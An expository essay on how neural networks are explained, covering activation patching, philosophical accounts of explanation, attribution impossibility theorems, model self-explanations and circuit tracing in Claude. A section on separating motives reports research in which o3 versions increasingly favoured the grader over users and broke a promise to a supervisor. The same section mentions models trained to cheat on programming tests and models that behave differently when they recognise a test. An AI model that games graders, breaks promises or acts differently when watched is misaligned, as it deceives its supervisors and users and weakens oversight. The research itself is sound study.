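# Mechanistic and Behavioural Explanations of Neural Networks: What Counts as an Explanation and How to Search for One

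## Two kinds of explanation and the words they need

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them repeatedly until the network gives the right outputs on a large set of examples. Engineers can read all of these numbers, of which there may be billions, and still not know why the network gives the answers it does.

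Researchers explain a neural network's behaviour in two ways. A behavioural explanation accounts for the model's outputs in terms of its inputs, or of goals and dispositions, without referring to the computation inside. A mechanistic explanation describes how the model's internal parts interact to produce the outputs. Researchers call the search for mechanistic explanations mechanistic interpretability, though they disagree about how much the name should cover.

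Suppose a camera films a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show over the next hour if the owner carries out some plan. The model correctly predicts that the picture will show the diamond. This may be because the diamond is safe. Or a thief may have taken it and tampered with the camera, and the model computed that the picture would look the same. The model's output is identical in both cases, but the owner cares a great deal about the difference. Some researchers hope to detect the theft by asking whether a prediction came about for the normal reason.

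The model's *weights* are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same whatever plan the owner feeds in. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes between a particular input and the output, so they change with the plan. An *input distribution* is a range of possible inputs together with how often each one comes up, such as the plans an owner considers on ordinary days. A *behaviour* is a regularity in the outputs over a stated set or distribution of inputs, such as "on ordinary days the model predicts the diamond 99 times in 100". "The model predicts the diamond" is too loose, because it leaves open which plans are meant.

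One explanation for the model's behaviour on ordinary days is that training rewarded accurate predictions and the diamond stays where it is on those days. This is correct, but it leaves out everything inside the model. Two networks with the same training could make the same predictions in different ways. One might keep a list of objects and leave their positions unchanged by default, while the other simulates light bouncing off atoms.

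### Changing a network from the inside

Researchers tell such routes apart by changing an internal value and watching what happens to the output. Such a deliberate change is called an *intervention*. *Ablation* removes the value, usually by overwriting it with zero or with its average over a dataset. *Activation patching* replaces it with the value from the same part of the network on another input. Suppose a network has two internal values, *a* and *b*, and its output is 2*a* + *b*. On one input, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so the output is 7. On another input, *a* = 2.

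- Ablate *a*: 2 × 0 + 1 = 1.
- Patch *a* from the other input: 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Activation patching can test for more specific information than ablation can. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry the information that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating an activation can spoil the answer by destroying any of these, whereas patching lets the experimenter choose which one to test. She runs the model on "The Louvre is in", stores the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one activation replaced by its stored value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark it is. Patching from an Italian translation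 of the sentence would instead locate information about the language. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) scores a patch by how far it restores the probability of the right answer, and warns that results are sensitive to details of the method.

A toy version of the vault shows how interventions can help and how they can mislead. Let *d* be 1 when the model computes that the diamond is in place, let *t* be 1 when it computes that the camera will show a false picture, and let the model predict the diamond on screen if either value is 1. On an ordinary day, *d* is 1 and *t* is 0, and ablating *d* removes the diamond from the prediction. On the day of the theft, *d* is 0 and *t* is 1, and ablating *d* changes nothing. The intervention therefore distinguishes two cases in which the model makes the same prediction. But if the thief has doctored the camera and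 not yet touched the diamond, both values are 1 and ablating either one alone has no effect. An experimenter who tests one part at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Heimersheim and Nanda's remedy is to patch in both directions. Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the value is sufficient, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, only the sufficiency test finds both, whereas if the behaviour needs both parts together, only the necessity test does. Real language models contain such arrangements. When certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) are ablated, backup heads compensate. McGrath and colleagues, whose work Heimersheim and Nanda cite, found that the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

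Even a clean intervention result can show that a part matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and gives an example from songbirds. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so the measured effect comes partly from the silenced region and partly from how the rest of the brain reacts. To establish a part's role, an experimenter has to state the operation she thinks it performs and predict which other quantities should change and which should not.

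### What philosophers count as an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what separates an explanation from an accurate description or a successful prediction. Neural network researchers borrow these philosophers' standards, often without saying so.

In Carl Hempel's model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes, an explanation is a sound deductive argument whose conclusion is the *explanandum*, the statement of what needs explaining. The premises must include at least one law of nature without which the argument would be invalid. For example, we can derive Mars's position next year from Newton's laws, the masses of the sun and Mars, and Mars's present position and velocity. Such an argument explains an event by showing that it was to be expected.

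Many arguments of this form explain nothing. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. In Wesley Salmon's example, one deduces that John Jones fails to get pregnant from the premises that he is a man who regularly takes birth control pills and that all men who do so fail to get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the example of a falling barometer, which lets one predict a storm but does not explain it. The owner of the vault can also mistake a prediction for an explanation. She may notice that the model predicts the diamond whenever the door log is empty and use this to forecast its outputs perfectly, although the log plays no part in the computation.

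In his interventionist account, James Woodward deals with these cases by asking what would happen if something were changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probability of E, only through C. An explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The charge on a wire helps to explain the electric field around it, and the wire's colour does not, because only changing the charge would change the field. Taking away John Jones's pills would change nothing, so they are not part of the explanation. Woodward requires a generalisation that holds under at least some interventions, but it need not be a law. Hooke's law, for example, holds for a spring until someone stretches it too far.

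Ablation and patching fit this account closely, including its idea of a limited range. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts used in the experiment. A patching study of the vault model on ordinary days may therefore be sound and still support no claims about the day of the theft.

Woodward's account does not require knowing the steps between cause and effect. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery while its mechanism of action remains unknown. The "new mechanists" give an account of these steps. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), the main source, defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In its standard example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse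 across a gap, bind to receptors, and so change the second cell's voltage. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each arrow must stand for a known activity, or the explanation is incomplete.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver holds that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse is only a "mechanism sketch", because it gives a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but does not describe how they open and close. Others reply that leaving details out can make an explanation better. The question matters for neural networks because all their details are available. A complete record of how a network computes an output from one input is a formal proof that the network gives that output on that input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward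 explanation" and points out that it always exists but is typically not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to sort these accounts. He held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The *computational* level covers what problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds because addition has the properties shoppers expect of a bill, such as a total that does not depend on the order of the goods. The *algorithmic* level covers the notation and procedure the device uses, such as decimal numerals added from the right with carrying. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. These can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds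 with a pencil using the same method as the register.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. They place activation patching and the study of artificial neurons at the implementation level. Analysis at the computational level starts from the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next piece of text. From this objective alone, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where this shouldn't matter. When they asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This behavioural explanation successfully predicts performance but doesn't describe how GPT-4 counted.

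Behavioural and mechanistic explanations do not correspond neatly to the top and bottom levels. Ku and colleagues also place behavioural experiments at the algorithmic level, since patterns of error can reveal a procedure, as they do in human psychology. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and call the dichotomy between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". They point out that studies of behaviour show what there is to explain and narrow down the mechanisms that could be responsible. This is a good point about evidence, but the two kinds of explanation remain distinct, because an account of the steps inside a model still describes those steps even when half the evidence for it came from behaviour.

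Marr's levels help to resolve some apparent disagreements. Several groups had analysed small networks trained on modular addition (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face) and reported different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed up levels, and finds one abstract solution that the different circuits share. But the levels don't by themselves provide an interpretation of a network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that without one, we can only call a trained network's vectors its representations and its whole computation its algorithm, which is of no use because it is true of every network.

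### Four questions that people run together

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson points out that we explain phenomena, never objects. "Explaining the brain" can only be shorthand for explaining everything the brain is involved in, and the same is true of explaining a language model. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the explanandum, the phenomenon to be explained, precisely enough to settle what kind of organisation an explanation must capture. "The model predicts the diamond on ordinary days" and "the model predicts the diamond under this particular plan" are different explananda and may need different explanations.

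The units of an explanation could be single neurons, features (properties that a network represents, often as directions in its activations), circuits, or patterns across populations of neurons. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. They cite networks in which a neuron's selectivity for some property was a poor guide to its importance for the task, and others in which changing a single interpretable neuron did alter the behaviour. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

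Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for lay audiences from explanations for theorists. Thompson asks whether the audience matters at all, since a true explanation sent by aliens would still be true even if no human could follow it. Lillicrap and Kording, whom Thompson discusses, say that to understand a network is to compress it into something a person can take in, such as a textbook. These positions are compatible if we distinguish explanation from understanding. Craver notes that the pleasure of feeling that one has understood is often indistinguishable from "the pleasure of misunderstanding", so that feeling is not a safe guide to either explanation or understanding.

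What an explanation must provide depends on its use. The owner of the vault needs only an explanation that distinguishes a safe diamond from a doctored camera. Someone who wants to steer a model's outputs, or predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs, needs something different. Many arguments arise when people answer one question about an explanation with a reply to another. When a critic complains that nobody can read a proposed explanation and its author replies that it predicts the model's errors, both may be right.

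### Four views

The behavioural view is that an accurate account of what a model does across inputs, sometimes in terms of goals, is explanation enough for many purposes. A second group looks for human-readable parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes their belief that careful study can uncover features, circuits and learned algorithms that a person can understand. A third group wants to match the network to a simple algorithm, so that intervening on a variable of the algorithm has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part of the network. This relation is called causal abstraction, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as aligning a low-level model with a high-level symbolic one. A fourth group wants a formal argument, weaker than a proof and open to revision, that deduces an estimate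 of the behaviour from the weights and the input distribution, even if no person can follow it.

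## Explaining a model by its behaviour

When describing a short animation script, Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, said that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced the error to the names of the function's two inputs, without looking inside the model. The script named the inputs "max" and "min", and the model made the mistake in 26 out of 30 answers. When an automated investigator changed the names to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the model made the mistake in only 1 out of 30.

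This explanation leaves out everything between the prompt and the answer, but people who favour behavioural explanations don't think much is lost, because users care about what a model does. Anyone who can run the model can check a claim about its outputs, and the same check works on any model, even if its weights are unpublished. The explanation also correctly predicts what happens when someone renames the inputs, so it answers a what-if question of the kind Woodward requires. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) similarly defines a model as intelligible if a person can predict how a change to one feature of the input will change the output. If an explanation gives the right predictions on new inputs, a diagram of the model's circuits seems to add only detail.

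### Scoring the parts of an input

Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. A history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because hospitals treated asthma patients quickly and aggressively. The model was accurate on test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated asthmatic. To catch this, a doctor needs to know which parts of the input raise the predicted risk and which lower it. *Input attribution* methods give each part a score for this purpose.

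The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient only covers tiny changes, whereas two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average of the training data. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes along the way. SHAP switches features from their baseline values to their actual values in many combinations and averages the effect of each switch. Both methods are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on the baseline. Both are also *linear*, which means that if the model adds together separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

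These properties can mislead. Suppose a model has one input, *x*, and its output is 0.8*x*² − *x*. The baseline is *x* = 0, where the output is 0. At *x* = 1 the output is −0.2, so any complete method must give *x* a score of −0.2. The slope at *x* = 1 is +0.6, so raising *x* slightly increases the output (to about −0.13 at *x* = 1.1), but a user would naturally conclude from the negative score that raising *x* lowers it. The score is the total change in output from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, while the user wanted to know what happens near *x* = 1.

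Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose a user wants to tell which of two behaviours a model has near some input, for example whether its output rises or falls with a loan applicant's income, and she sees only the scores from a complete and linear method. Let her *sensitivity* be the chance that she detects the first behaviour when it is present, and her *specificity* the chance that she correctly rules it out when the second is present, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

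specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss predicts a model's behaviour near an input as well as the attribution score does. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it far away, around the baseline, to give the score any chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore receive the same score. The proof applies only to classes of models flexible enough to allow such changes, so it covers neural networks but not linear models.

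Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets to test whether the bad cases in their worst-case theorem are rare in practice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two related local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across retrained versions of a model. Equally good models can differ in which of two such features they rely on more, so a single ranking that orders the two will be wrong about one of the models.

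Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to state the question exactly and then run the model many times. Suppose the question is whether the output ever changes by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ, and the output can never change faster than *L* times the feature. With *n* random trials, the chance of catching such a change is

1 − (1 − 2ε/*L*δ)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five trials detect it 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. This favours the behavioural view, since the theorem limits what a summary of behaviour can reveal and the remedy is to observe more behaviour. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The same test on ten pixels together takes about 20,000 runs.

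### Predicting the answers to altered questions

Language models can explain their answers in words, and we can score an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. *Precision* is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers, counting only questions the explanation bears on. *Generality* is how varied those questions are.

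Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. One reader sees both the answer and the explanation, while another sees only the answer and assumes that the model answers biology questions correctly.

| Related question | Model's answer | Prediction with explanation | Prediction without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can owls fly? | yes | yes | yes |
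| Can ostriches fly? | yes | yes | no |
| Can penguins fly? | no | yes | no |

The explanation has a precision of 3 out of 4. Its success on ostriches counts even though ostriches cannot fly, because the target is the model's answer and not the truth. But the reader without the explanation also gets 3 out of 4, so the explanation has given no overall help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with a *normalised simulatability gain*:

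(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

Here the gain is (0.75 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = 0. If the model's explanation had been that all birds except penguins can fly, the first reader would have scored 4 out of 4, and the gain would have been 1.

Chen and colleagues did not compare their readers with readers who lacked the explanation. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge. In one case the model answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because bacon is pork and pork is uncommon in a Muslim-majority country, but then answered that it is not hard to find pork belly there. Precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations more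 useful for prediction.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 more recent models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the pairs came from real records, such as those of heart patients or employees, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped other models predict its answers, with gains of 11% to 37%. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one model with a gain of 36%, a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%.

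The average includes some bad explanations. Between 5% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the number of deaths was equal. When continuing straight would have killed four women and swerving would have killed four men, it chose to swerve.

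These scores also depend on who is predicting and on how the experimenter alters the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and models. They raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points but a stronger one's by only 15, because the stronger model already predicted well without them. Adding background facts to the questions worked well as a test for the weaker model but poorly for the stronger one. A gain is therefore meaningful only for a stated predictor and a stated set of questions.

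### What models can report about themselves

If a model's explanation of its own answer helps people predict the model's behaviour, the model may be using information about itself that nobody else has, or the explanation may be one that any competent observer could have written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the first possibility the privileged access hypothesis, under which a model interpreting itself can use internal values that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

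Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with other models' explanations. Self-knowledge may account for the difference, but other models' explanations provided most of the benefit.

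Experiments have had conflicting results on whether a model can be trained to explain or predict itself better than other models can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain itself did so better than other models trained to explain it, even more capable ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on records of how changes to a prompt had changed each model's behaviour. They found no sign of such privileged access, because each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training did work, though, since on unfamiliar prompts, models trained to predict themselves did almost as well as a much stronger model that read the same conversations.

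Models' general descriptions of themselves have been less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool, then measured how often they did. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. When the models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The self-descriptions apparently reflected how AI assistants tend to behave, with little that was specific to the model itself.

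Another way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask it for a change to the input that would flip its answer, and try the change in a fresh conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that such proposals are unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models propose better changes. It also reports that one way of prompting produced changes that were smaller and closer to human reasoning but flipped the answer less often.

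I would reconcile these results by the kind of question.

A model's explanation of a particular answer usually helps to predict its answers to similar questions, but its descriptions of its general tendencies add little beyond what is true of most models. On the behavioural view, privileged access is useful but not required. A model may misdescribe its internal steps, as models have done for simple addition, and still give an explanation that predicts its answers.

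### Beliefs and goals as predictions

People also explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. It means treating the system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what such an agent would do, given certain beliefs and desires. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) contrasts this with simpler ways of predicting things. Size and weight are normally enough to predict how a piece of wood will behave, and a machine's functions are normally enough for the machine, but neither is enough for an animal or a person.

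The stance should be used with care, because one can invent a desire for anything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example of an apple that falls because it wants to reach the ground. This explanation is about as simple as gravity, but it predicts less accurately what the apple would do in other circumstances. When a person buys coffee, however, the desire is the better explanation. An account in terms of cells would be vastly more complicated than "she wants coffee" and would not predict enough extra to justify the complexity.

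Philosophers disagree about whether successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it shows that it has those beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system believes something to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief helps us predict what it does. On a rival view, belief requires some internal structure that represents what the system believes, so behaviour alone cannot establish that the system has the belief. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) regards everyday remarks such as "my phone thinks we're in the car park" as harmless shorthand, because nobody takes them too seriously, but urges more care with language models.

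Language models are also harder than people to predict from their apparent beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that these beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief that predicts a model's answers in one conversation may therefore not predict them in the next.

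### Separating two motives

Even in a stable context, two goals can predict the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. The resulting model may aim to do what its developers intend or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both goals produce the same outputs whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two goals by teaching models that the grader rewards something different from what other people want.

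They began with matters of style that have no right answer, such as whether Python code should build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. A language model wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers about who prefers which. The researchers then trained two copies of the model under test:

- The first copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
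- The second copy learned that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If comprehensions appear in 80% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the gap is +50 points and the model follows the grader's preference. A negative gap means it follows the users' preference. The documents described only preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

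Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models may disbelieve such statements or recognise a test. Teaching only one party's preference failed in early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favours comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Giving two parties opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

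To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

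They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each other party (users, leadership and EU law) grew during training. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

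| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version often stated its choice in its written reasoning, but the measurement does not depend on that. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had led them to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for its version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

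The growth during training is stronger evidence than the size of any single gap. If one party's documents were more persuasive, that would distort every gap but would not explain why the gap grows from one version to the next. The evidence still comes from a single training run, and from retrained copies whose behaviour may differ from the original's in other ways. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes fail to recall the documents during complex tasks.

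### When better inputs are not enough

The two possible motives illustrate the main objection to behavioural explanation, which is that two mechanisms can produce the same output on every tested input and different outputs on the rest. The natural response is to design inputs that distinguish them. Renaming "max" and "min" provided such inputs for Gemma's mistake, and an untreated asthmatic would provide one for the pneumonia model. Højmark and colleagues went further by changing what the model had learned, but they still inferred the answer from its outputs.

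This reply works only if someone has thought of the rival mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigator tries 5 to 15 changes that look promising for each prompt. The researchers expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they rely on the measured effect of each change rather than on the explanation. Trying every possible change is impractical because the number of trials grows so quickly with the number of features.

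Sometimes a tester cannot supply the decisive input. If a model behaves well only when it expects someone to check, the tester needs to see how it behaves when it expects no check. Højmark and colleagues show that models can recognise a conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user for that reason. Teaching models about the conflict through documents avoids this for now, but the researchers are unsure that it will work on future models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

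In other cases, no change to the input alters only the factor being studied. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of asking whether a model's unspoken awareness of being tested caused its behaviour. A prompt rewritten to look less like a test also differs from the original in other ways, and any of these could change the model's behaviour.

The owner of the vault has a related problem. She can vary her plan and watch how the predicted picture changes, and so learn a good deal about how the model responds to plans in general. But she wants to know why the model predicted a diamond for this plan. If the thief's tampering is good enough, every variation of the plan that leaves the tampering in place will produce the same picture as a safe diamond would.

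## Explaining a model by parts that people can understand

If the owner of the vault can look inside the model, she can search for a part that tracks the diamond and a part that tracks the camera, and see which of them was active when the model predicted the picture. She then doesn't have to rely on finding a plan that exposes the thief. People who explain networks by human-readable parts hope to do this in general, by breaking the computation behind a behaviour into parts whose roles a person can state and showing how the parts connect. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections that carries out a particular task.

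In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network alone. A language model only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, while the product around it also picks a word, runs tools and may have the model write out its reasoning. Reading that reasoning helps explain the product, so it falls outside the definition. This restriction matters because people use products rather than bare networks.

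An *ontic* explanation refers to things that exist in the network. The explanation "the model trusts the camera" might predict the vault model's outputs well, but it is only a rule of thumb if nothing inside the model corresponds to trust.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. This rules out explanations that cite only a correlation, such as that between a barometer reading and a storm, or a purpose, such as the heart's function of pumping blood.

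An explanation is *falsifiable* if an experiment could show it to be wrong. "This neuron has something to do with quotation marks" is barely falsifiable, because almost any result would fit it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to be faithful in a strong sense, which means that its intermediate steps must match the network's activations at each layer, as well as matching the final output. None of this requires that a person be able to follow the explanation. They separately conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They concede that the whole project is intractable if the conjecture is false.

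Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires this kind of explanation for the whole system. Input attribution and similar methods each explain one narrow aspect of a single output, and even combined, their results don't show how a system will respond to something new. Testing cannot show this either, because there are too many possible inputs. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. An attribution method would have highlighted the label without explaining why the model relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

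The example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have found the mistake without looking inside CLIP, so looking inside helped by suggesting what to try. This also required understanding only one kind of neuron, not how CLIP works as a whole.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

The search for a circuit is easiest to follow in a small model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied transformers (the usual design for language models) that OpenAI had trained on Python code to have unusually few connections. One of the circuits they found adds the quotation mark that closes a string.

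1. They chose a behaviour. Python programmers can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark and must close it with the same one. The test inputs differed only in the opening mark, and the model had to predict the closing one.
2. They chose candidate units. These were individual neurons, the channels inside attention heads, and the places where each layer reads from or writes to the *residual stream*, a shared set of values that runs through the whole network.
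3. They intervened. An automatic procedure froze as many units as possible at their average values while keeping the model's error on the task below a fixed limit.
4. They assembled the surviving units into a circuit and worked out by hand what each one does. This took about a day for each circuit and included patching experiments to check the descriptions.
5. They tested the circuit by freezing everything outside it, which left performance intact, and then by freezing only the circuit, which ruined it.

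The finished circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

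This explanation comes close to meeting all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, but only for this task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, and only some of the units have the same meaning across all the training data. Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits they analysed by hand because those looked simple. They also warn that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

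### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ordinary models are much harder to take apart. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a method from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers train a *replacement model* to imitate the original's layers of neurons with 30 million features, which are easier to understand than neurons and of which only a few are active at any time. For each prompt, they copy the original's attention patterns and correct the imitation's errors. To build an *attribution graph*, they then calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, discard the weak links, and group features with related meanings by hand.

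To find out what a feature does in addition, Lindsey and colleagues recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths that run in parallel:

- One path handles rough size. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path handles the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

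Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and Claude answers 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Claude's account predicts the right sum but describes the wrong computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

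The last-digit feature also turned up in unexpected places, including a list of academic references. Claude was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is strong evidence that the feature plays a causal role in the prediction.

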